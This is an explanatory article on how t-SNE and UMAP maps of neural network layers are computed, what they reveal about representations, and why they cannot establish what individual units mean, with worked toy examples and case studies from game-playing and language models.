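# What t-SNE maps and prototype autoencoders show about a neural network, and why they cannot say what its individual units mean

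## Units, activation vectors and two ways of studying a layer

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which becomes the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights used in these computations, but nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should stand for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they mean.

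Some methods describe a layer as a whole. t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data, turns a layer's responses to many inputs into a flat map on which inputs with similar responses tend to be near each other. A prototype autoencoder explains a prediction by how close the input is to a few learned typical cases. Other methods study one unit at a time to find what makes its activation large, or how the output changes when someone alters that activation.

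*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several things people meant when they called a model interpretable. It classes t-SNE pictures and explanations by similar example as "post-hoc" interpretation, which can be useful without showing how a model works. It treats "decomposability", which means that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation, as a separate property. In practice, it is easy to infer decomposability from a post-hoc picture. For example, a map on which dogs and cats form separate clumps looks like evidence that some number in the layer stands for "dog". Whether it is depends on what goes into the map, so this section starts with the data that both families of method use.

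### The activation table

Running a set of inputs through a network and recording what one layer outputs gives a table with one row per input and one column per unit. A unit is one of the numbers the layer outputs. Each row is the activation vector of one input, which is the layer's full output for that input. Each column holds one unit's values over all the inputs. Together, the rows are the layer's representation of those inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write this table as a matrix R with N rows and D columns in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks.

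An example with four photographs and a layer of two units is enough for most purposes. Unit 1 outputs 1 if the photograph contains a dog and 0 if it does not. Unit 2 outputs 1 if the scene is outdoors and 0 if it is indoors.

| Input | Unit 1 ("dog") | Unit 2 ("outdoors") |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 1 | 0 |
| Dog outdoors | 1 | 1 |
| Cat indoors | 0 | 0 |
| Cat outdoors | 0 | 1 |

This toy layer is unusually easy to interpret because its labels are true by construction. Real layers come without labels and are much wider. The five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image classifier that appears in much of the early work on units, have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017).

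In a convolutional layer, what counts as a unit depends partly on how the analyst arranges the table. The layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each channel produces a grid of numbers for each image. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which presents a method for comparing layers, arranges these grids in two ways. To compare two versions of the same layer, it uses one column per channel, with an entry for every position in every image. To compare different layers, whose positions do not correspond, it gives each position of each channel its own column.

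The choice of inputs matters more. Raghu and colleagues point out that a complete lookup table of a neuron's output for every possible input would fully describe the function it computes. No one can build such a table, so they use the neuron's responses to a finite dataset instead. Two units that differ only on inputs outside the dataset therefore have identical columns. If both dogs in the toy example are brown and neither cat is, the four photographs cannot distinguish a unit that responds to dogs from one that responds to brown animals.

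### Comparing rows and reading columns

Whole-representation methods compare rows. t-SNE starts from the distances between pairs of activation vectors. A prototype autoencoder measures the distance from an input's vector to each of several learned points in the same space, so a prototype behaves like an extra row in the table. Checking whether the layer represents "dog outdoors" and "cat outdoors" similarly means comparing (1, 1) with (0, 1), using all the units at once.

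Unit-level analysis means reading down a column instead. The entries for unit 1 are 1, 1, 0, 0. Someone who compares them with the photographs can see, without looking at any other unit, that the 1s belong to the dogs.

Neuroscientists have used both approaches for decades. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, call the study of columns "tuning". A cell in the visual cortex, for example, may fire most strongly for edges at one angle. They call the study of rows "geometry", and define the geometry of a representation as all the pairwise distances among the responses to a set of stimuli. The two approaches developed in largely separate literatures. Researchers who recorded from individual neurons usually described their results in terms of tuning, while geometry became common among those who used brain imaging. Methods for comparing two artificial networks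 divide in much the same way. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) sorts them into those that learn an explicit mapping between the networks' units and those that compare tables of similarity between inputs.

The term "activation vector" can refer to either a column or a row. Raghu and colleagues use it only for the column, which has one neuron's response to each input, though they acknowledge that people more often consider the row, which is the layer's response to a single input. Below, "activation vector" means the row.

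### Distance, direction, basis and rotation

Comparing rows requires a measure of how far apart two of them are. Treat each activation vector as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and write aᵢ(x) for the output of unit i on input x. The Euclidean distance between inputs x and y is the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

d(x, y) = √[(a₁(x) − a₁(y))² + … + (a_D(x) − a_D(y))²]

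The squares of these distances are easier to work with, since they spare us the roots. "Dog indoors" and "cat outdoors" differ by 1 on each unit, which makes their squared distance 1 + 1 = 2. The full set for the toy layer is:

| | Dog indoors | Dog outdoors | Cat indoors | Cat outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog outdoors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat indoors | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
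| Cat outdoors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The points for the four inputs sit at the corners of a square. Of the six pairs, the four along the sides are at squared distance 1. The two across the diagonals, each a dog in one setting and a cat in the other, are at squared distance 2.

A direction is a weighted combination of units. Give every unit i a weight vᵢ, and the value of input x along the direction v is

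v₁a₁(x) + … + v_D a_D(x)

With the weights (1, −1), the four photographs score 1, 0, 0 and −1 in the order of the table, so the dog indoors scores highest along this direction and the cat outdoors scores lowest. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for every other unit. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) uses the same formula, with different weights, for the value of unit i and the value along an arbitrary direction v, and can then search for the images that score highest on either.

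A basis is the set of axes in which one writes the activation vectors down. Szegedy and colleagues use the term natural basis for the one with an axis per unit. If eᵢ is the axis of unit i, then

a(x) = a₁(x)e₁ + … + a_D(x)e_D

which for "dog outdoors" comes to 1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1). Nothing forces anyone to use these axes. A spot in a city has one pair of coordinates along the street grid and another along north and east, and it is the same spot.

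A rotation is a change of basis that moves all the points together as a rigid body. It replaces every row a(x) by

a(x)Q, where QᵀQ = I

Here Q is a square matrix, Qᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Mathematicians call such a Q orthogonal. The definition is a little broader than the everyday meaning of "rotation", since it also includes reflections and reorderings of the units. Klabunde and colleagues note that all these transformations preserve the Euclidean distances and angles between activation vectors. Shifting every row by the same constant vector also preserves the distances, though it isn't a rotation. Stretching only one axis does not preserve them.

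Whether a layer and its rotated copy count as the same representation depends on what the analyst wants to learn. For comparing networks, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a good similarity index should give the same score before and after a layer is rotated. Klabunde and colleagues agree that this is often sensible, but they make an exception for representations whose axes have a fixed interpretation, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) in which an axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

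### What "the meaning of a unit" can mean

Suppose someone says unit 1 means "dog". They could be making at least three different claims, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

A claim about what a unit means may be a claim about which inputs give it a high value and which give it a low one. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat this as one half of a description of any network component. The usual evidence is a collection of the inputs that activate the component most. They are wary of this evidence, citing, among other things, work on the language model BERT in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from.

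A claim about what a unit means may instead be a claim that it matches a human concept. The researcher then starts from a list of concepts and looks for components that fit them. In Network Dissection, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the list has 1,197 visual concepts, and a unit whose best match is not on the list will score poorly even if it behaves consistently. Knowing what activates a unit does not always settle which concept to name. For one unit in the fourth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, human raters chose "windows", while the method's best match was a chequered texture.

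A description of a unit may instead be a claim about what the unit causes downstream, in later layers and in the output. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as the other half of a description and would prefer to have both. The two halves can differ a good deal. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model feature (their features include single neurons and directions) that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it shifted the model's output towards war. Together, the two halves suggest that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone.

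In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored best in the original project. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the test strings that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered only 50% of the strings on which the neuron activated. The labels were therefore unreliable even as descriptions of when a neuron activates, before considering what effect it has.

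Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output. For a neuron labelled with years, one can give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with the value it takes for another year, and see whether the answer changes to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. This is a demanding standard for one neuron, since if a network spreads a concept over many units, each of them would fail the test. It is still the right standard for anyone who hopes to edit a model by changing a single unit. Huang and colleagues distinguish what a unit encodes from what the model uses.

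The toy layer shows why the distinction is needed. From its first column we can see which of the four photographs activate unit 1, and by comparing that column with the animals in the pictures we can see that the unit matches "dog". But we can't learn what the unit does from either of these. If every weight leading out of unit 1 were zero, the column would be the same, yet the unit would have no effect on the rest of the network.

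### The question

Anyone who has all the table's columns can compute the distance between any two of its rows, which is what Kriegeskorte and Wei mean when they write that tuning determines geometry. Whether the columns can be recovered from the distances is a harder question.

A table of distances has an entry for every pair of inputs and none for any unit, but it still holds a lot of information about the layer. Kriegeskorte and Wei treat the geometry as characterising all the information that a decoder could extract from the layer. In the toy layer, two inputs that differ only in the animal are 1 apart, two that differ only in the setting are also 1 apart, and two that differ in both are 2 apart. Someone who saw only these six distances would expect them from a layer that keeps the animal in one unit and the setting in another, and might conclude that the layer has a unit for dogs. Whether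 that inference is sound depends on whether comparisons of rows can tell us what a column means.

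## How t-SNE turns activation vectors into a map

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, gives each row of the activation table a position on a flat page. Hinton and Roweis introduced the parent method, stochastic neighbor embedding or SNE, in 2002. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) changed two of its formulas, and the result is the version people use today.

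A flat page cannot reproduce all the distances between rows with hundreds of entries, so t-SNE turns the distances into affinities, which measure how strongly two inputs count as neighbours. It then arranges points on the page so that their affinities match those in the layer as closely as possible. The toy layer has only four photographs, so every step can be worked by hand.

### From distances to affinities

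Number the inputs from 1 to n, and write dᵢⱼ for the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors of inputs i and j. t-SNE centres a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, on input i and gives every other input j a share in proportion to the curve's height at that distance:

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), summing over every k except i

Here σᵢ is the width of the curve around input i. The shares add up to 1, so p(j | i) behaves like the probability of getting j when picking a neighbour for i at random. An input is never its own neighbour. Because the curve falls steeply, inputs several widths away get a share near zero.

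Each photograph in the toy layer has two others at squared distance 1 and one at squared distance 2. With every width set to 1, the heights are e^(−1/2) = 0.607 for each of the nearer two and e^(−1) = 0.368 for the third. The three heights add up to 1.581. Dividing each height by that total gives "dog indoors" a conditional affinity of 0.384 for both "dog outdoors" and "cat indoors", and 0.233 for "cat outdoors".

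### Perplexity

A width of 1 is convenient for hand calculation, but in practice nobody sets the widths directly. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the program finds the width for each input that produces it. The definition uses the entropy H of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread:

H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i), and perplexity = 2^H(i)

If the shares are split evenly among k neighbours, the perplexity is k. A perplexity of 30 therefore means the shares are about as spread out as they would be with 30 equal neighbours. For the toy layer, H is 1.55 bits and the perplexity is about 2.93. It is just below 3 because each photograph has three neighbours with slightly uneven shares.

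Perplexity rises with the width, so the program can find the right width by repeatedly narrowing a range of candidates. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) points out that only one width gives each input the chosen perplexity, which must lie between 1 and n − 1. Narrowing the toy widths to 0.5 lowers the perplexity to 2.42, while widening them to 2 raises it to 2.995, just below the maximum of 3.

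Separate widths also allow for uneven data. An input in a dense region gets a narrow curve and an isolated one gets a wide curve, so both have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range for this number and used 40 in their own experiments. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) report in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* that most programs now default to 30.

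This procedure discards some information about the distances. If all of them double, the widths double too and the affinities stay the same. Bergam and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every squared distance also leaves the affinities unchanged. If the toy layer's squared distances were 11 and 12 instead of 1 and 2, every height would shrink by the same factor, the factor would cancel in the division, and the affinities would again be 0.384 and 0.233. The map would be the same even though the four photographs would be nearly equidistant, which is one way a map can exaggerate clusters.

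Even the shape of the bell curve matters little. Böhm and colleagues replaced the Gaussian affinities with a yes-or-no rule that counts two inputs as neighbours if either is among the 15 nearest to the other. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the map was almost identical. For large datasets, current programs keep affinities only for each input's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity, and set the rest to zero. t-SNE therefore mostly uses information about which inputs are near each other in a layer.

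### Making the affinities symmetric

The share p(j | i) usually differs from p(i | j). An isolated input still has to distribute its full share among the others, although each of them may have many closer neighbours. t-SNE combines the two values into one joint affinity for the pair:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n

The affinities over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders, add up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula because a single Gaussian formula for all pairs would give an outlier tiny affinities with every other input, and its place on the map would hardly affect the result. Averaging guarantees that each input's affinities add up to more than 1/(2n).

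The toy layer is already symmetric, so this step only divides by 4. The joint affinities are 0.0959 for the four pairs at squared distance 1 and 0.0582 for the two pairs at squared distance 2.

### The crowding problem and the heavy-tailed curve

t-SNE also computes affinities between points on the map, based on the distance rᵢⱼ between points i and j. SNE used a Gaussian for these affinities too, and its maps tended to bunch up in the middle without gaps between natural clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

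A flat map has too little room to preserve all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. If inputs fill a ten-dimensional region evenly and one of them has 10 others within distance 1, about 10,000 more lie between distance 1 and distance 2. On the map, the ring between those distances has only three times the area of the disc inside it. A map that shows the nearest inputs to scale therefore has to place most of the moderately distant ones much too far away.

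If the map uses a Gaussian, this misplacement pulls moderately distant pairs slightly closer together, because they have a small affinity in the layer and almost none on the map. The combined pull of many such pairs crowds the points into the centre. *Beyond I-Con* (2025) works through the case of d + 1 clusters that are all at distance 1 from one another in d dimensions. Keeping them at least that far apart on a flat map forces some pairs to a distance that grows like √d. SNE's cost function penalises those pairs heavily, so minimising it brings some clusters too close together.

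An earlier remedy, UNI-SNE, gave every pair on the map a small background affinity, so that distant points repelled each other slightly. It usually outperformed SNE, but users had to run ordinary SNE first and add the background afterwards. Otherwise, if two parts of a cluster separated early on, almost all of the affinity between them came from the background, and moving them closer made almost no difference.

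t-SNE replaces the Gaussian on the map with a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, also known as the Cauchy distribution:

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + rᵢⱼ²), and qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z

where Z is the sum of w over all pairs. This curve has heavy tails, which means that it falls slowly at large distances. SNE's map curve, exp(−r²), drops to half its peak at a distance of 0.83, and the Student curve does so at 1, which is not very different. To reach one hundredth of the peak, however, the Gaussian needs a distance of 2.1 and the Student curve needs almost 10. Leaving the division by Z aside, close neighbours therefore stay at about the same distance, while a moderately dissimilar pair can sit several times further apart with the same affinity. Its position no longer produces a mismatch, so the unwanted pull goes away.

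Users can choose how heavy to make the tails. *The Tree-SNE Tree Exists* (2025) describes a family of curves that includes SNE's Gaussian, the standard t-SNE curve, and curves with heavier tails than any ordinary t-distribution. It uses progressively heavier tails to bring out finer groupings. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) calls the t-SNE remedy opaque and proposes enlarging distances explicitly instead. In its example of ten equally separated clusters in ten dimensions, the clusters overlap on the map without the enlargement and separate with it.

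### The objective and its forces

t-SNE scores a map by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The objective C is zero if the two sets agree exactly and positive otherwise. Because each logarithm is weighted by pᵢⱼ, drawing two close neighbours far apart raises C much more than drawing two unrelated inputs close together.

The gradient shows how the cost changes as a point moves. If yᵢ is the position of point i on the page, then

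∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

and the program moves the point in the opposite direction. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the terms of SNE's similar gradient to springs. When pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, the pair is too far apart on the map and the spring pulls. When pᵢⱼ is smaller, the spring pushes.

Böhm and colleagues separate the sum into its two parts:

attraction: Σⱼ pᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

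repulsion: Σⱼ qᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

Attraction acts almost entirely between neighbours, because pᵢⱼ is close to zero for all other pairs. Repulsion acts between all pairs and stops the points from collapsing onto one spot. It depends only on the points' current positions on the map, so the layer shapes the map only through attraction.

The heavy tail also changes how attraction varies with distance. In SNE, the attraction between two neighbours keeps growing as they move apart on the map. In t-SNE, it is proportional to r/(1 + r²), where r is their distance on the map, so it peaks at r = 1 and then declines. The decline is gradual, so *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) simplifies when it describes the effect as confining attraction to points that are already near each other on the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton count the remaining long-range attraction as an advantage,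 because it can reunite parts of a cluster that separated early.

### The toy map

Suppose we first map the four photographs by copying their original square, with sides of length 1. The w values are 1/2 along the sides and 1/3 across the diagonals, which give map affinities of 0.0938 and 0.0625, compared with targets of 0.0959 and 0.0582. Points that share a side are therefore slightly too far apart and attract each other, while points on a diagonal are too close and repel each other. At each corner, the push along the diagonal is stronger than the two pulls along the sides combined, so the square grows.

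It stops growing when the ratio between the two map affinities equals the ratio between the two targets, which is e^(1/2), or 1.649. For a square with side s this means

(1 + 2s²) / (1 + s²) = 1.649

and therefore s² = 1.85 and s = 1.36. The map affinities are then 0.0959 and 0.0582, the same as the layer's, and the cost is zero. Swapping "dog outdoors" and "cat outdoors" on this square would raise the cost to 0.075, since it would put two pairs of neighbours on the diagonals.

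The side length of 1.36 depends on the perplexity as well as the layer. With widths of 2 instead of 1, the matching square has a side of 0.39, even though the activation vectors are the same. If the perplexity is below about 2.87, no square matches exactly, because the ratio on the left of the equation stays below 2 however large s becomes.

### Starting and running the optimisation

Real data rarely allow an exact match, so the program has to improve the map step by step. Van der Maaten and Hinton start with all the points scattered at random in a tiny cloud around the centre of the page. At each step the program computes the gradient and moves every point against it, adding a fraction of the point's previous move to build up momentum:

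Y(t) = Y(t−1) − η ∂C/∂Y + α(t) [Y(t−1) − Y(t−2)]

Y is the full set of positions, η sets the step size, and α is the fraction of the previous step carried over into the next. The published pseudocode has a plus sign before η, but reducing the cost function requires a minus sign. They ran 1,000 steps, with α at 0.5 for the first 250 and 0.8 after that.

The cost function is not convex, so the program can settle on an arrangement that no small move improves even though a better one exists. A technique called early exaggeration makes this less likely. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4. Affinities near zero stay near zero, but those between neighbours become much too large for the map to match, so neighbours pull together into tight clumps. The empty space between clumps lets them move past one another into a better overall layout before the affinities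 return to normal. Current programs typically use a factor of 12 for 250 steps, according to Böhm and colleagues.

Two runs from different random starts can still produce different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that map quality varied little between runs and considered the differences acceptable. A more recent review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), notes that modern programs benefit from an informative starting layout. A common choice comes from principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects the data onto the directions along which they vary most.

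Van der Maaten and Hinton also used PCA to compress each dataset to 30 columns before computing any distances. One dataset was a sample of 6,000 MNIST digits, each described by the brightness of 784 pixels. The resulting map separated the ten digits almost perfectly. The program placed the points without using the digit labels, which served only to colour them afterwards. Likewise, if a map of a network layer has colours for "dog" and "cat", t-SNE did not use those labels to place the points.

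### UMAP and the attraction-repulsion spectrum

UMAP, which McInnes and colleagues published in 2018, is the main alternative to t-SNE. Like t-SNE, it attracts neighbouring points and repels all points from one another, but its clusters are usually tighter and farther apart. Böhm and colleagues showed that t-SNE produces maps much like UMAP's if exaggeration continues to the end, with attraction multiplied by about 4. A factor of about 30 gives maps like those of ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks. As the factor grows without limit, the result approaches that of Laplacian eigenmaps, an older technique. Standard t-SNE, with a factor of 1, has the strongest repulsion of the four methods.

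Stronger attraction relative to repulsion shows gradual transitions better but separate clusters and local neighbourhoods less well. On MNIST, standard t-SNE kept 34% of each image's 15 nearest neighbours among its nearest on the map. That share fell to 12% at a factor of 4 and 6% at a factor of 30.

UMAP's stronger attraction comes from a shortcut in its computation. For each attraction between two neighbours, the program applies only a few repulsions (five by default) from randomly chosen points. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) shows that this amounts to replacing t-SNE's Z with a fixed and much larger number. For the 70,000 MNIST images, that number is about 490 million, while Z typically ends up at a few million. Neighbours have to move much closer together to match it. Consistent with this, *ActUp* (2023) finds by experiment that changing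 the normalisation is enough to switch between the two kinds of map.

### The map's axes

A finished map has a horizontal and a vertical axis, but neither measures anything. The affinities qᵢⱼ depend only on the distances between map points, and the cost depends only on the affinities. Sliding, turning or flipping the whole map therefore leaves the cost the same. The toy square is an exact match in any orientation. Here are two of them, with the centre of the square at (0, 0):

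| Photograph | Sides parallel to the axes | Turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (0.68, −0.68) | (0.96, 0) |
| Dog outdoors | (0.68, 0.68) | (0, 0.96) |
| Cat indoors | (−0.68, −0.68) | (0, −0.96) |
| Cat outdoors | (−0.68, 0.68) | (−0.96, 0) |

In the first version, the horizontal coordinate is positive for dogs and negative for cats, so a reader might label that axis "dog". In the second, the horizontal coordinate puts "dog indoors" at one end, "cat outdoors" at the other, and the other two photographs together in the middle. Both maps have a cost of zero, so t-SNE gives no reason to prefer either one.

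De Bodt and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out axis labels such as "t-SNE 1" and "t-SNE 2", and their reasoning also applies to UMAP. They make an exception for plots of PCA itself, whose axes are particular directions in the data. Starting t-SNE from a PCA layout gives repeated maps of the same data the same orientation, which is one reason Böhm and colleagues did it. That orientation comes from the starting layout, and any other would satisfy the t-SNE objective equally well.

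## What a map of a network layer can show, and how far to trust it

The axes of a t-SNE map mean nothing, so a reader can only use it to see which inputs lie near each other and which form separate clumps. Researchers have still drawn many conclusions from such maps, first about programs that play video games and more recently about language models.

### Maps of a game-playing network

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games using only the screen pixels and the score. The network estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. Its developers used t-SNE to map the last hidden layer before those estimates. Their Space Invaders map combined game states from two hours of the program's play with states from 30 minutes of human play. Points from the two sources fell into overlapping clusters, which the researchers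 took as a sign that the representation also suits situations that other players reach.

This is a claim about neighbours, the kind t-SNE supports best. Anyone with the activation table could check it without a map by counting how many of the nearest neighbours of each human-play state come from the program's play. Neither the map nor the count shows whether DQN would play well from those states, and the only way to find out is to have it play from them.

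Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied maps of this kind much more closely in *Graying the black box*. For each of three games, they recorded the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer over 120,000 game states, reduced the 512 values for each state to 50 with PCA, and ran t-SNE on the result.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel up one side so that the ball bounces above the wall. On the map, Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters of states in which the program was digging a tunnel on the left and four in which it had finished. They could not have learned this from the map alone. They identified the clusters by writing code that extracted features such as the ball's position and the number of missing bricks from each screen, then colouring the points by those features. They found the order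 of events by drawing arrows between successive states. One cluster came from an emulator bug that let the ball through a tunnel before it was fully open, the kind of surprise that maps are good for finding.

Zahavy and colleagues' results for Seaquest, a submarine game, show how a reasonable reading of a map can go wrong. The player scores by shooting enemies and rescuing divers. The map separated states with a collected diver from states without one, but the network's estimate of future reward did not rise when a diver was available or on board. The separation therefore did not show that the network had learned the value of rescuing divers. The researchers also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the estimate. In one state the diver's pixels mattered, but the program shot at the diver as if it were an enemy. In another, the network did not pick out the diver at all.

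Zahavy and colleagues also automated the clustering, using the two map coordinates and the reward estimate as input. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better than theirs. This is an easy test to pass, and it shows that the clusters follow the course of the game better than chance. But the algorithm relied mostly on the map's coordinates, so it would have picked up any false boundary that t-SNE had introduced. De Bodt and colleagues advise clustering the high-dimensional data instead and keeping flat maps for exploration and communication.

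Plots like these became common in research on game-playing networks. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) includes a tool for making them, but points out that each plot shows only one agent's representation, which makes it hard to compare agents.

### Maps of language models

When language models add several long numbers, they often get a digit wrong by exactly one. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by giving Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so at each digit it must account for any carry from columns it has not yet written. The researchers used UMAP to map the final layer's activation vectors at the fifth digit.

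The map has ten clumps, one for each digit the model might write. Each clump divides into three strands, according to whether the carry from the right is 0, 1 or 2. Most of the wrong answers lie in the sparse gaps between clumps or between strands.

The ten clumps are less informative than they look. The model outputs the digit whose output vector best matches the final activation vector, so inputs that lead to the same digit must already have something in common at that layer. The strands are more informative, because the output step does not require the layer to still encode the carry once the digit is determined.

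Wen and colleagues have evidence for this that does not depend on the map, although the map seems to have helped them decide where to look. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict some quantity from an activation vector, and found that these could recover the carry. They also proposed that the model estimates the amount flowing into a column, with some noise, and rounds down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the amount flowing into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. If the model works this way, its mistakes should be most common when the true amount is close to a whole number. They report that the errors follow this pattern.

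*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) maps all 28 layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using the same problems in several languages. Points cluster by language in the earliest and latest layers and mix in the middle ones. The pattern appears with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one method. The paper concludes that the middle layers encode more universal meanings, but the maps only partly support this. Mixing shows that the inputs are no longer grouped by language, not that they are grouped by meaning. To test that, one could check whether a problem's nearest neighbours in the layer include its translations.

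### Separation on the map and in the layer

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will show the clusters in a dataset if they are distinct enough. Bergam and colleagues review these results, which date from 2017 to 2019. The broadest result, by Arora, Hu and Kothari, covers data from several well-separated clouds of points, each with a single peak, such as Gaussians. But in 2021, Yang and colleagues collected real datasets that have clusters but do not meet the theorem's conditions, and t-SNE failed to show the clusters even after reasonable tuning.

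Under these guarantees, clusters in the data produce clusters on the map. Someone reading a map has to infer in the other direction, from the map to the data, and Bergam and colleagues proved that this inference cannot recover how strong the clusters in the data are.

As the previous section explained, adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, and the proof relies on this. You can do this to an activation table by adding one new unit for each input, which outputs √(C/2) for that input and 0 for all others. Any two inputs then differ by √(C/2) on two of the new units, so their squared distance grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. The new units provide no information about which inputs are alike, but they make the distances between inputs more equal relative to their size.

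To measure the effect, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For each input, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all the inputs. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 if the clusters hardly differ. Suppose two photographs of dogs are at distance 1 from each other, two photographs of cats are also at distance 1, and every dog is at distance 3 from every cat. The score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. After adding 100 to every squared distance, the distances are √101 = 10.05 within a species and √109 = 10.44 between species, and the score is 0.04. t-SNE has the same set of possible maps for both tables, at any perplexity.

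Bergam and colleagues built a larger example from a standard dataset of 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. They constructed an "impostor" dataset by raising the squared distances between cells. The clusters look equally distinct on the two t-SNE maps, but the tables of distances show that the impostor's clusters are much less separated. The order of the distances is the same in both datasets, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours. The impostor's map therefore groups the cells correctly but exaggerates how distinct the groups are.

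The invariance can be useful. Independent noise in a wide layer adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and that shared amount does not affect the t-SNE map. When Bergam and colleagues sampled from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more equal as the dimension rose, but the maps still showed the two real clusters. Running PCA first makes the invariance inexact, though Bergam and colleagues could still produce similar maps from data with very different cluster strengths. UMAP also showed the impostor as well-separated clusters, but in different places.

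The same property can make a map unstable. Take any two maps that t-SNE could produce from two datasets of the same size. If we add a large enough constant to all the squared distances in both datasets, the distances in both become nearly equal to one another, yet the datasets still produce the two different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and got strikingly different maps by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. They chose those changes to alter the map, but distances in high-dimensional data are often close to equal, so this isn't only a theoretical concern.

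### Hubs, lost neighbours and outliers

Adding one input can also break up the clusters on a map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated correctly. They then added one point at the average of the others, and the clusters disappeared.

This happens because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to most points than they are to each other. If each of 2000 coordinates has a variance of 1, two points from the same cluster are typically about 63 (√4000) apart, but each is only about 45 (√2000) from the cluster's centre. If the cluster centres are not too far apart, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most points in the dataset. It then takes a large share of their affinities, especially at low perplexity, and pulls them towards itself.

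The effect persisted with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several such points could still change the shapes of its clusters. A point at the exact centre is unlikely to occur by accident, but researchers sometimes add reference vectors to a map as landmarks. Wen and colleagues added the model's ten digit vectors and state that these do not alter the geometry. Redrawing the map without the vectors would test this claim.

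Hubs like this are hard to draw in two dimensions. Suppose one input has 100 neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. A faithful map would put all 100 within some radius r of the hub and more than r from each other, but only five points can fit that way in a plane.

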